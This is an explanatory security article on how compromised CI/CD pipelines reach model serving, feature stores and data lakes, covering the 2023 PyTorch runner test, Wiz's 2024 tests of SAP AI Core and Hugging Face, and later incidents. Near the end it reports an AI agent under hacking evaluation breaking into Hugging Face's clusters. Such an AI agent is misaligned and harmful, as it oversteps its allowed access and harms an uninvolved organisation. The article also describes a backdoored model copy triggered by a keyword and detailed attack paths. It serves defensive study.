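# How a compromised CI/CD pipeline reaches model serving, feature stores and data lakes

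## How a delivery pipeline connects to models, features, data and monitoring

A CI/CD pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, build and release software after someone changes its code. In continuous integration (CI), developers frequently merge small changes into a shared codebase, and a machine builds and tests each one. CD stands for either continuous delivery, in which the pipeline installs the tested change in a test or staging environment, or continuous deployment, in which it also releases the change to customers with no further human step. These definitions follow *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), guidance from two United States security agencies, NSA and CISA. Each job runs on a machine or container, called a runner, that the CI/CD service or the company itself provides. A job often has to prove its identity to other systems,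 either by using a secret (a password, key or token) or by taking on a role (a named set of permissions in a cloud account).

Organisations that run machine learning use the same pipelines to deploy models and to change the systems that supply those models with data. Someone who takes over the pipeline may therefore gain the permissions of many jobs at once. Such attacks have already come through AI software. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, which forwards requests to many model providers and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names a compromised security scanner in the project's own pipeline as the likely origin of the malicious releases of March 2026. The blast radius of an attack is everything the attacker can read, change or stop from one point of compromise. Its size depends on which permissions lead from one system to the next, and a single code change uses most of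 those permissions.

### One code change, from test job to live predictions

Suppose a company scores card payments for fraud. Its model uses features, which are computed inputs such as the number of payments a card has made in the past hour. An engineer changes the code to count payments over the past day instead. The steps that follow are based on the sequence in Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating machine-learning systems. The guide doesn't specify identities or permissions, so the roles below are invented for this example.

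The change starts a test job, which runs under a test role. In ordinary software the job would test code, but Google Cloud says a machine-learning pipeline should also test data, data schemas and models. The job therefore also checks that the code produces the new feature as expected and that the model's error falls when it trains on a few sample records. The company has given the test role a month of real payments from its data lake, the large shared storage for raw and processed data from which it makes features and training sets. A build job with its own role then packages the code as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

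Next, a deploy job takes on the deploy role and installs the image. Most of what it installs is another pipeline, the training pipeline, which runs under a training role long after the deploy job has finished. The training pipeline reads data, trains a model and evaluates it. If the model passes, the pipeline puts it in the model registry, the store from which the company deploys approved model versions. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a security study of machine-learning platforms, compares the registry to version control for models.

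The company's deployment tooling, again using the deploy role, now points the model endpoint at the new version. An endpoint is a running service that answers requests with a model's outputs, and this one has a serving role. For each payment, it fetches the card's current features from the feature store, a database of computed model inputs with an offline part for training and an online part for live predictions. A feature job fills both parts from the data lake, and the engineer's change also altered that job's code. Google Cloud recommends a shared store because it keeps training inputs consistent with those used for live predictions. However, anyone who can write to the shared store can affect both the current model's outputs and the next model's training.

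Finally, the endpoint logs its inputs and scores to the data lake. A monitoring job compares recent values with older ones and can start a new training run when they diverge. Once the company knows which payments were fraudulent, the logged payments become training data.

| Identity | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Test role | Source code, a month of real payments | Test results |
| Build role | Source code, outside packages | Container images |
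| Deploy role | Images, model registry, settings in every environment | Training pipeline, feature job, endpoint, alert rules |
| Training role | Data lake, offline features | Model registry |
| Feature role | Data lake | Both parts of the feature store |
| Serving role | Model registry, online features | Prediction logs |
| Monitoring role | Prediction logs, features | Nothing directly, but may start a training run |

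### Why access gathers in the pipeline

The deploy role can change more than any other because a job that installs software in every environment needs permission in every environment. Palo Alto Networks' *Visualizing Your CI/CD Ecosystem From an Attacker's Perspective* (2023) describes deployment pipelines that often contain credentials with write access to the container registry, to Kubernetes (which runs containers across many machines) and to other parts of production. A company with twenty endpoints can write a separate deployment job with a narrow role for each, or one job with a role that covers them all. The single job is less work to maintain, but an attacker who compromises it can reach every endpoint.

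A delivery pipeline needs access to data for some of its tests. Many of the checks on Google Cloud's list could run on a few made-up records. Deciding whether a new model beats the one in production is harder with made-up records, because the comparison needs past cases with known outcomes. Google Cloud also asks for consistent performance across segments such as customer regions, which takes more cases. The comparison job therefore needs to read something close to real customer data. If it shares a runner with unreviewed code, that code can read the data too.

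How much jobs share depends on the CI/CD service. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, studied GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in service. Each job there consists of steps that share its secrets, files and permissions, and many of these steps run third-party components. GitHub issues each job a temporary token for the code repository. Developers can restrict that token for a job but not for a single step, so a component that checks spelling has the same rights as one that publishes a release in the same job. Of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories, Moazen and colleagues classed 46.3% as overprivileged. The figure covers only GitHub's own token, not the cloud roles and stored secrets that matter more to a company with a data lake. It also comes from public projects, so it is better evidence that excess permissions are common than of how common they are at machine-learning firms.

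Separate jobs are more isolated, because GitHub gives each one a fresh runner instance by default. A company that keeps its own long-lived runners can lose this protection, since files or processes left by one job may still be there when the next job runs with different secrets. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Insufficient Pipeline-Based Access Controls?* describes how malicious code on a runner with excessive access can move to other systems inside or outside the CI/CD service. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, included this weakness in its 2022 list of ten CI/CD risks. The list also cites the breach of Codecov, a code-testing tool, in which attackers took secrets from the environment variables of thousands of build pipelines. These variables are settings that every program in a job can usually read.

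The deploy role also controls monitoring. When the engineer changes a feature, its normal range changes too, so the company keeps its alert rules beside the model code and lets the deploy role install both. An attacker with that role could replace a model and raise the threshold that would have revealed the replacement. GitHub's permissions create a similar problem on a smaller scale. Moazen and colleagues rate read access to security events as a medium risk, because it exposes information about vulnerabilities, and write access as a high risk, because it allows someone to suppress the alerts. Write access to check results allows someone to fabricate them. If an organisation wants its alerts to keep working after a pipeline compromise, a different identity has to control them.

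### How changed data becomes a changed model

Conventional software behaves differently after someone changes its code or configuration, and companies have built their reviews around those two events. Automatic retraining is a third event that can change a system's behavior. JFrog explains that an ordinary pipeline might run a nightly build because the source code changed, while a machine-learning pipeline might run a nightly training because the data set changed. Google Cloud lists other triggers for retraining, including a fixed schedule, a drop in the model's performance, and drift (a significant change in the distribution of the data).

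Suppose an attacker can write only to the fraud company's data lake. The attacker relabels a few thousand fraudulent payments as legitimate. That night the training pipeline reads the records under its own valid role, then trains and registers a model. By morning the endpoint may be serving the new model. The attack requires no code commit and no credential for the registry or the endpoint.

Validation may catch tampered data. Google Cloud recommends checking the data before training and the model afterwards. If the records have the wrong structure, with missing or unexpected features, the pipeline should stop so that data scientists can investigate. If the structure is right but the statistics have changed, the guide treats this as a sign that the world has changed and the model needs retraining. That is the correct response to real drift, but an attacker who preserves the format and alters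 the values may trigger the retraining that builds those values into the model.

The check on the finished model compares it with the current one on a test set, which should catch a model that has become plainly worse. The check is weaker when the test set comes from the same lake as the training data, because the attacker may have altered both. Slow changes are even harder to catch. *SecMLOps* (2026), a framework for adding security to machine-learning operations, warns that attackers can exploit drift by gradually shifting the data. It proposes tracking data distributions, prediction confidence and the stability of feature importance along with accuracy. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) warns that staff may mistake the damage for natural drift, though it cites no incident. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in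 Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, raises the same concern about devices that adapt their models to one person's data over time, where a corrupted retraining loop could gradually degrade safety-critical behaviour.

A person may approve a training pipeline without approving each model it produces. Google Cloud suggests releasing a new version of the pipeline to production manually, after several successful runs in a pre-production environment. The models that the released pipeline then trains can go into service automatically. In the fraud company, a person approves the engineer's change once, and the pipeline then produces perhaps a hundred models.

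### The permission graph

A table of roles shows what each identity may do. It does not show where an attacker can get to from any one of them, because control of one row may lead to another. For that one needs a permission graph. Its nodes are jobs, identities and resources such as the data lake or an endpoint. An arrow, or directed edge, runs from one node to another when control of the first gives control of the second or access to it. The blast radius of a node is the set of nodes that can be reached from it by following edges. In symbols, for a graph with nodes *V* and edges *E*:

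R(v) = { u ∈ V : a directed path leads from v to u }

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied the same idea to office networks, with machines, user accounts and security groups as nodes. A machine had an edge to an account if that user had logged in there, since malicious software on the machine could act as the user. The account had edges to every machine the user administered. If a path led from one node to another, an attacker who held the first could take the second, and withdrawing a permission deleted an edge. In an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, the software identified changes that reduced by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could start a large-scale spread. Dunagan and colleagues attributed the original exposure to many locally reasonable grants of privilege that nobody had the tools to assess together. The fraud company's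 roles fit that description, since each has a sensible purpose.

Code-hosting services are now central to such graphs. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) calls GitHub "an interchange between systems", because it depends on a company's login service and can give access to cloud accounts. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in this point because it sells software for mapping these routes, but the incident described below supports it. Its documentation also defines an "impact count" as the number of objects that could be compromised through an attack path. The count is a usable measure of reach, but it gives an empty test folder the same weight as the fraud endpoint, so defenders also need to know which objects it includes.

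Edges also differ in what they allow. An attacker with write access can alter a resource, usually delete or stop it, and sometimes use it to get further. An attacker with read access can copy the data, which may be the worst part of the incident for the people in the records, but the path normally ends there. Secrets are the exception, because anyone who can read an identity's secret can act as that identity. Permission to read a secret should therefore appear in the graph as an edge that gives control.

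Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* distinguishes relationships that let an attacker take over the next node from those that do not, and notes that two harmless relationships can combine into a dangerous one. In its example, from Microsoft's directory service, two replication permissions together allow an attack on stored passwords. The same can happen in a model registry where one role can upload models and another can mark them as approved. Neither role alone can change the endpoint, but a job with access to both can. A graph that treats every permission separately will miss that edge.

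### Credential paths and artefact paths

An attacker can move along the graph in two ways. On a credential path, the attacker uses a secret or role obtained in one system to access another. On an artefact path, the attacker alters a package, image, model or data set in one system, and another system trusts and uses it.

A 2025 break-in used both paths, although the account of it doesn't involve any machine-learning systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how the attack began on the artefact path, when a tampered software package reached a developer's computer through an update to a code-editor plug-in and stole the developer's GitHub token. Two days later the attackers were using the token to search the victim's pipelines, where they found the credentials of a service account, an account meant for programs rather than people. The service account let them take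 on a deployment role at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that had permission to create other roles. Less than 72 hours after stealing the token, they had used the deployment role to create an administrator role. With the new role they read files in cloud storage and terminated production servers and databases. The victim detected the activity three days after the first compromise and removed the attackers' access.

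The GitHub job got access to AWS through OpenID Connect instead of a long-lived AWS key. AWS trusted GitHub to identify the job making the request and issued temporary credentials in return. Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but they don't close the path from GitHub to AWS, since anyone who can run the right job can request new ones. Google Cloud blames the breadth of the role's permissions and recommends least privilege, which means giving each job or service only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

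Artefact paths work differently in machine learning because a model file may contain a program. JFrog found that most model formats in use in 2024 could execute code automatically when loaded. An attacker who replaces such a file in the registry can change the model's predictions and also run code on the endpoint that loads it, with the serving role's permissions. Data sets that execute code are much rarer, but a data set without code can still carry an attack if a model is retrained on it.

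The fraud company's test job, deploy role, data lake and endpoint are enough to show how the two sorts of path interact. Suppose someone, for convenience, has put the deploy role's secret on the test runner and given the role write access to the lake. The graph of these four nodes then has four edges.

- Test job to deploy role: a credential edge, through the secret on the runner.
- Deploy role to endpoint: a credential edge, with write access.
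- Deploy role to data lake: a credential edge, with write access.
- Data lake to endpoint: an artefact edge, through automatic retraining. It carries an attack only if the attacker can write to the lake.

An attacker begins in the test job. The table gives the blast radius as the company withdraws permissions.

| Permissions in force | Test job can change | Test job can only read |
|---|---|---|
| All four edges | Deploy role, data lake, endpoint | – |
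| Deploy role loses its access to the endpoint | Deploy role, data lake, endpoint | – |
| Deploy role also drops to read-only access to the lake | Deploy role | Data lake |
| Original permissions, but no deploy secret on the test runner | – | – |

Surprisingly, in the second row the attacker can still influence the model through the data, even though the company has withdrawn the deploy role's access to the endpoint and an audit of the endpoint's permissions would show this. Making the lake read-only protects the model, but the attacker can still copy the customer records. Removing the secret from the test runner fully closes off this starting point, but it doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the deploy role some other way.

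The two kinds of path also need different repairs. Rotation, which means replacing a secret and invalidating the old one, closes a credential path to anyone still relying on the stolen copy. It does not fix an altered model already in the registry or false records already in the lake. For artefacts, defenders use pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or content hash, and provenance records, which are signed statements of the source and pipeline that produced an artefact. Neither helps much if the genuine pipeline made the bad artefact, as happens when it retrains a model on altered data.

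A permission graph shows possible routes, but some are much harder to use than others. Someone with the deploy role can replace the fraud model, while someone with access only to the data lake can just influence what the next model learns, and validation may reject the result. More detail in the graph helps distinguish these cases. In an example from Palo Alto Networks, the same vulnerable library leads to a customer database in one cluster but to nothing in another, where the program never loads it. A permanent key creates a lasting edge, while a temporary role on a runner creates one only for the few minutes that the job runs. Environment separation removes whole groups of edges at once by keeping development, testing, production and data in accounts or networks that do not trust one another by default.

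## PyTorch, 2023: test machines that led to release and cloud credentials

In the summer of 2023, two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, showed that it matters little if a stolen job credential expires after a few minutes, as long as the thief can stay on the runner and wait for the next job. They were testing PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training machine-learning models that began at Meta and now belongs to the Linux Foundation. They began by correcting a typo and eventually obtained credentials for PyTorch's releases and its AWS storage. They released no malicious code and reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. Stawinski published the details in January 2024.

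Many companies run PyTorch in their training jobs, and often in their endpoints. A tampered release would have started an artefact path, and its code would have run with whatever permissions those jobs had. The test did not touch any company's feature store or data lake.

### Reused runners and the approval rule

By default, GitHub runs each job on a fresh virtual machine, called a runner, and destroys it when the job ends. A project can instead supply its own machine, called a self-hosted runner, but then has to secure it. PyTorch had reason to use its own machines because much of its code can only be tested on specialised hardware such as GPUs.

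A self-hosted runner installed with the standard steps is reused from job to job. Unless the project destroys the machine between jobs, a program started by a stranger's test job can still be running when a later job receives credentials with write access to the repository.

Strangers can run test jobs because public projects accept contributions from anyone. A contributor edits a copy of the repository, called a fork, and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edits. GitHub can then test the proposed code automatically. Khan explains in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023) that the contributor may also rewrite the workflow, the file that defines the jobs, and so choose which runner they use. GitHub gives ordinary jobs from forks a read-only token and no secrets, as Houwing (2026) notes in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, a history of the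 service's security settings. These limits work well on a machine that GitHub destroys after the job, but not on a reused one, which will later hold other jobs' credentials.

The remaining barrier was human approval. GitHub announced in April 2021 that a collaborator with write access would have to approve workflow runs from first-time contributors. But under the default setting, a contributor with one merged change no longer needs approval. According to GitHub's documentation, the approval policies are meant to prevent unexpected use of computing time on GitHub's own runners. GitHub tells projects with self-hosted runners to consider the risk of running outside code, whatever approval setting they choose.

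Khan had already got past this barrier at GitHub itself. In July 2023 he corrected a single character in the repository for GitHub's standard runner images. This made him a contributor, which let him run code on the repository's self-hosted machines, and he stayed on one of them for five days. GitHub paid him $20,000. Khan stressed that the staff who accepted the correction had done nothing wrong, which seems fair, because they had no sign that accepting a typo fix would also give him access to machines. To address this, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), commenting on the PyTorch test in *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*, asked for separate buttons to approve one run and to trust a contributor's future runs.

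### What the researchers did

PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and several self-hosted runners that were reused between jobs. Its public history showed that jobs from earlier contributors started without approval. Khan and Stawinski got a typo fix merged, then opened a draft pull request whose jobs ran their code on three of the machines. As SecurityWeek reported in *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise*, they kept their access by installing their own runner on the PyTorch machine. They used GitHub's official runner program, which contacted the same servers as the existing runner, so security software was unlikely to flag it.

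The researchers then waited for other people's jobs. Some of those jobs carried repository tokens with write access, which the researchers copied. Each token expired when its build ended, but PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so they could soon get another. They used the first token to delete the logs of their own jobs. Defenders who rely on logs that the repository token can delete may therefore lose the evidence early in an attack.

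A weekly maintenance job used two of the most valuable secrets, none of which were on the machine they controlled. The job ran on a GitHub-hosted runner that GitHub destroyed afterwards. But with the stolen repository token, they could start the job and change a script it relied on, in a separate branch (a parallel version of the code). The altered job received the same secrets as the genuine one. A disposable machine protects a job from whatever ran there before it, but not from an attacker's code in the job itself.

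| Secret | What the researchers did with it | What it opened, or would have opened |
|---|---|---|
| Repository tokens from running jobs | Deleted logs, renamed a release, started other jobs | Adding a malicious download to PyTorch's release page |
| Two personal access tokens for GitHub, belonging to PyTorch's automated accounts | Took them and checked their permissions | More than 93 repositories, many of them private, with administrative rights over several |
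| AWS keys for uploading releases | Took them, listed the stored files and confirmed write access | Replacing release files in AWS storage |
| A publishing token for conda, a package distribution system | Saw its name in the workflow files | Probably publishing packages through conda, though they did not test this |

They also saw further AWS keys and GitHub tokens, which they left alone because they thought the point was proved.

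The researchers renamed a release, which proved that the token could alter the release page, but they uploaded no file. They also inferred a route into PyTorch's main code, which they did not test. Changes to the protected main branch needed approval, but the weekly job held tokens for two automated accounts, one that could propose a change and another that could approve it. A third automated account could then merge it. Earlier pull requests suggested that this would work. Praetorian, the security firm where Stawinski worked, states in the summary of a conference talk that the two researchers could contribute code directly to the main branch, a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

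The AWS keys gave write access to files that included production releases, but the researchers did not know which download services used those files. It is therefore unknown how many users a replaced file would have reached.

### The path from test job to release

The permission graph for the test begins as a single chain and branches once the attacker holds a repository token.

| Edge | Status in the test | What would have removed it |
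|---|---|---|
| Contributor with one accepted fix → reused test runner | Used | Approval for every outside contributor's run |
| Reused test runner → repository tokens of later jobs | Used | A disposable runner for each job |
| Repository token → GitHub release page | Used to change a name | A token without write access |
| Repository token → jobs that hold secrets | Used | A token that cannot change branches or start jobs |
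| Jobs that hold secrets → personal GitHub tokens → main code → next release | Tokens taken, the rest untried | Personal tokens limited to one repository and one task |
| Jobs that hold secrets → AWS keys → stored release files | Write access confirmed, no file replaced | AWS permissions available only to the upload job |

Removing either of the first two edges would have stopped everything after it. Past the branching point, a single fix would have protected less. If PyTorch had restricted only its AWS keys, its release page and main code would still have been exposed.

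Stawinski recommended the stricter approval rule as the easiest of these repairs, but it depends on a maintainer noticing something wrong. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to be especially alert to changes in workflow files, and the researchers' pull request did contain such a change. But maintainers of a busy project have to make that check many times a day, and the rule doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a member's account.

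A disposable runner doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it has to be on a network where an attacker can reach nothing useful. From the machine he had compromised at GitHub, Khan could reach the login page of an internal system that managed virtual machines, and he had found administrator credentials for it. Destroying a machine also doesn't clean anything it has shared with other jobs. Houwing describes research by Khan in 2024 in which a job with a read-only token and no secrets got around the same barrier by altering an artefact, the cache of stored build files that a release job later used.

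Narrower tokens do not keep an attacker out, but they limit what the attacker can take. Some jobs needed repository tokens with write permission, but PyTorch could have withheld that permission from jobs that shared a machine with outsiders' code. It could also have kept the token that proposed changes and the token that approved them in separate jobs. Short-lived job credentials could have replaced the stored AWS keys, but the attacker could still have reached AWS, as in the 2025 break-in.

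### PyTorch's response

PyTorch had been warned earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, ran code on one of its self-hosted runners and received a $10,000 bounty. Young did not show what the access led to. Khan and Stawinski filed their report on 9 August. In October Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated, and they replied the same day that they did not think it was fully mitigated. In December Meta paid them $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late.

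According to the researchers, PyTorch had chosen a set of other controls instead of requiring approval for every outside contributor. They had not studied the new controls closely enough to judge them. *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, a later addition to PyTorch's security policy, does require approval for pull requests from anyone who is not a member. To keep the number of approvals manageable, PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access. Many people are still trusted, but a maintainer now has to choose each one deliberately, whereas a merged typo fix used to be enough.

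The policy does not mention Khan and Stawinski's test, yet several of its rules remove edges that they used:

- Jobs that build or upload releases run only on disposable runners, and they build from scratch without the shared cache.
- Upload jobs can run only from protected branches.
- The credentials for publishing to the main package indexes stay out of GitHub's secret storage altogether, so a person has to complete each release by hand.
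- PyTorch does not publish program files on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write access could overwrite them.

PyTorch acknowledges that building from scratch is much slower, and it accepts the delay only for releases. It still reuses some ordinary test runners to save money and keep machines available, and the policy warns that an attacker could remain on one between jobs. For that reason, PyTorch says it does not rely on GitHub's repository secrets. In effect, the project has left attackers some way onto its test machines but tried to keep them from reaching anything valuable from there. These principles, which also appear in PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6.0, describe the intended design, and no published repeat of the 2023 test shows how well they work.

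### GitHub's defaults in 2026

The approval rule that Khan and Stawinski got past is still GitHub's default. It requires approval only for first-time contributors, though a project can choose a stricter setting that covers all outside contributors. GitHub now warns beside the default setting that a malicious user could avoid needing approval by getting a simple typo fix accepted.

GitHub still relies on advice to protect self-hosted runners. It warns that they are not guaranteed to be clean, disposable machines, and that anyone able to open a pull request from a fork may be able to compromise them and take secrets. Organisation owners can opt to prevent individual repositories from creating them. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* says public repositories should generally never use them. For projects that do so anyway, it recommends disposable runners and manual approval of every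 outside contributor's run. When the PyTorch test became public, SecurityWeek reported that Khan and Stawinski had identified thousands of other exposed repositories.

Houwing records that in February 2023 GitHub made repository tokens read-only by default, but only for new organisations and repositories. Older ones had to opt in, and anyone with write access to a repository can still raise a job's permissions by editing its workflow file.

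GitHub added several protections in 2026 after a run of attacks on open-source projects, but most of them address routes other than the one used in the PyTorch test. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) describes a block, in public repositories unless a policy allows otherwise, on a trigger that gives a job access to the repository's secrets even when an outsider's pull request started the job. The PyTorch test used the ordinary pull-request trigger, which remains available because its jobs receive no secrets of their own. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* describes a June change that stops less trusted jobs from altering the cache they share with others, which addresses the kind of attack Khan demonstrated in 2024.

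GitHub announced in July 2026 that it would automatically hold potentially malicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. This protection might have caught the researchers' pull request. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub has not disclosed how it identifies these runs or what error rate it expects. A project that reuses runners can't safely rely on the hold instead of the stricter approval setting.

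GitHub's March 2026 roadmap proposes tying each secret to particular branches and workflows, so that a modified workflow would not receive it. This restriction could have kept the personal tokens used by PyTorch's weekly job from a job the researchers started on their own branch, even after they had stolen a repository token.

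## SAP AI Core and Hugging Face, 2024: shared systems behind many customers' models

Companies that train and host models for paying customers run strangers' code, as PyTorch did when it tested public contributions on its own machines. A training job is a program the customer has written, and some model files contain programs too. These companies often run many customers' jobs on one cluster, a group of machines that Kubernetes manages together, and rely on software to keep the customers apart.

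In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested how well SAP AI Core and Hugging Face separated their customers from one another. In both tests, Wiz started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained access to systems that also served other customers. Wiz sells tools for finding such weaknesses, but SAP and Hugging Face both acknowledged the findings and fixed the flaws.

### From a training job to SAP's internal network

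Businesses use SAP AI Core to develop, train and run models. The service can read a customer's data in SAP's databases and in other companies' clouds, so customers store access keys in it. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, describes a test that Wiz ran from a regular customer account. Wiz submitted a file describing a job, and SAP's cluster started a container to run it. Wiz could run its own code there without exploiting a flaw, because the service is meant to run customers' code.

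At first the container could reach very little because a network proxy running beside it filtered its traffic. SAP's admission controller, which checks a job's settings before the job starts, blocked attempts to run the container with an administrator's rights. But it didn't block two other settings. One let the job inspect the neighbouring proxy, where Wiz found a token for reading the cluster's network configuration. The other let the job run under the proxy's user identity, and since the filter exempted the proxy's traffic, it exempted the job's traffic too.

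Wiz could then contact SAP's internal systems, several of which accepted requests from any program that could connect to them. The log service returned its full settings on request, including the AWS keys it used to store logs. Those keys opened a storage bucket with logs from customers' containers and from SAP's own services, though SAP says its own services' logs were not sensitive. Wiz also found six shared file systems on AWS that required no credentials. They held code and training data sets in folders labelled by customer.

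Anyone on the network could view and edit those files, so an attacker could have tampered with customers' training data, as in the fraud company's data lake. Wiz describes listing the files but does not mention changing any.

### The deployment tool as cluster administrator

Wiz's most interesting find was Tiller, the server part of an older version of Helm, a tool that installs applications on Kubernetes. Tiller takes a package describing an application and creates the containers and permissions the application needs. To install any application, Tiller needs broad rights over the cluster, much as the fraud company's deploy role needs permission in every environment. By default, Tiller accepted instructions without checking who sent them.

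Wiz read secrets from Tiller that gave read and write access to SAP's internal image registry and the server that stored its software packages. An attacker with these secrets could have copied SAP's internal software or altered an image that AI Core would later run for its customers.

Wiz took over the cluster by using its write access to Tiller to install a package whose container had administrator rights over everything there. An attacker with those rights could have entered other customers' containers, copied their models and data, and changed the models' outputs.

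The same rights gave access to the secrets that customers had stored in AI Core. Wiz demonstrated this on its own account, where it could read plain-text keys for AWS storage, a data lake in SAP's HANA service and an outside image registry. It also found an SAP key with permission to read and replace SAP's images in Google's registry. Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised, but a malicious customer could have used other customers' keys to move from AI Core into their data lakes.

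The table shows what would have happened if SAP had fixed only one of the weaknesses. The second column is inferred from Wiz's account.

| Only weakness closed | What the training job could still have reached |
|---|---|
| Way around the network filter | Nothing beyond its own container |
| Log service that returned its AWS keys | All the other systems, and probably the logs too, because a cluster administrator can usually read such keys |
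| File systems without credentials | All the other systems, and probably the files too, through the containers that used them |
| Deployment tool without authentication | Logs and shared files |

Fixing the network filter looks like the best single repair, but relying on it alone would make everything depend on one barrier. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and on 16 February SAP fixed the first vulnerability and rotated the relevant secrets. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the patch using two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed all the vulnerabilities by 15 May.

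Wiz argues that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. That seems right if the protection covered every service, since the file systems alone would have exposed customers' training data. Like SAP, another machine-learning provider trusted its own network too much. Praetorian tested that provider's platform from a free trial account and warned that an attacker could have taken data from internal databases that trusted the platform's network.

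### A Hugging Face model that ran code when loaded

Hugging Face hosts models, data sets and applications that its users upload. Its Inference API lets people try a model on the company's machines. When Wiz tested the service, users could upload models in pickle, a Python format that can execute code when a program loads the file. Hugging Face scanned these files and marked the ones it considered dangerous, but it still ran them because much of its community relied on the format.

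In a test published in April 2024, Wiz altered a copy of the language model GPT-2 so that loading it ran Wiz's code. The company uploaded the copy as a private model and requested a prediction, and the code ran on Hugging Face's cluster. Wiz then made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran commands when a prompt contained a chosen keyword. This version would probably have passed a validation check that compared its answers with the original model's.

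The container was running on one of the cluster's machines, called a node, in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. AWS gives each node a role and supplies the role's credentials to programs on the node through a metadata service. Wiz's container could query this service, and so obtained the node's credentials. With them, Wiz could list the containers in the cluster and read secrets that would have let it move further. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models, though it does not describe opening any.

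Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service. A safer file format would have prevented the model file from running code in the container, but a service that runs customers' own programs cannot rely on file formats alone. Its operators have to assume that some containers run hostile code, and the metadata setting limits what that code can do.

### One image registry for many customers' applications

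Wiz also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts users' applications. The user supplies build instructions, and Hugging Face uses them to build a container image, which it then runs. Wiz first ran its code inside the running application and found that environment well isolated. It then put code in the build instructions, which Hugging Face executed on a different system.

The build system stored finished images in an internal registry that also held other customers' images. Wiz's build had permission to read and overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced another customer's image and waited for Hugging Face to run it as that customer's application. Wiz later described such an attack as theoretical in its summary of the test.

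Testing only the finished application would have missed this flaw, because the build needed write access to the registry, as builds in CI/CD pipelines generally do, and the running application did not. Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries and limiting access to them. Authentication alone would not have been enough if all builds shared an account, because each build should be able to write only its own image. Hugging Face could also have prevented a replaced image from running by pinning each application to the exact content hash that its build produced.

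Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the test, and had separated and strengthened the areas where models run. It considered banning pickle files but chose to keep scanning and labelling them for the moment, and advised users to keep them out of production. It also promoted Safetensors, a safer format developed by one of its engineers. By then Hugging Face was using Wiz's products and had announced a partnership with Wiz, so neither company was a disinterested judge of the repairs.

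Within weeks, Hugging Face had a real breach. BeyondMachines reported that in the week of 27 May the company detected unauthorised access to authentication secrets in Spaces. It revoked the affected tokens and urged users to switch to ones with narrower permissions. The breach involved stored secrets, not the image registry, so it does not show that the flaw Wiz found was still open.

### Shared clusters in 2025 and 2026

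Later research found similar weaknesses beyond these two companies. In 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw that affected many managed AI providers. It was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that lets containers use GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take full control of the machine it ran on, and if several customers shared that machine, the attacker could reach all of them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, August 2026) reviewed specialised GPU clouds and concluded that most had poor security. The review covered container escapes, network policies and monitoring dashboards that several customers share.

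An attacker may not need a container escape or a known software vulnerability to steal credentials. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) uses records of Microsoft's Kubernetes service to reconstruct a breach that involved neither. A malicious package arrived in a container that was serving a model, and 86 seconds later identity credentials had left the cluster. A human responder is unlikely to stop a theft that fast, so the credentials need narrow permissions.

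The closest match to Wiz's 2024 test was a real intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it began when a malicious data set caused the company's data-processing software to run code. The intruder then gained control of a node, took cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Later that month, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traces the intrusion to an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for its hacking ability.

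trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis based on Hugging Face's account, explains that the agent obtained a node's role from the metadata service. Wiz had recommended blocking that step two years earlier. The 2024 test concerned the inference service, while the 2026 intrusion started in data processing, so Hugging Face may have fixed the first cluster without applying the same restriction everywhere.

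The agent also found an administrator credential that worked on more than one cluster, and it gained full control of two clusters within a second. Dividing a system into clusters does little to contain an attacker if one credential opens several of them. Two other secrets would have extended the attack in different ways:

- A signing key would have let the agent create valid tokens of its own. Replacing stolen tokens would not have stopped it until Hugging Face replaced the key as well.
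- A GitHub token had permission to change source code and propose changes. In the PyTorch test the researchers went from the code repository towards cloud storage, but here the path ran from a data-processing job back to the code.

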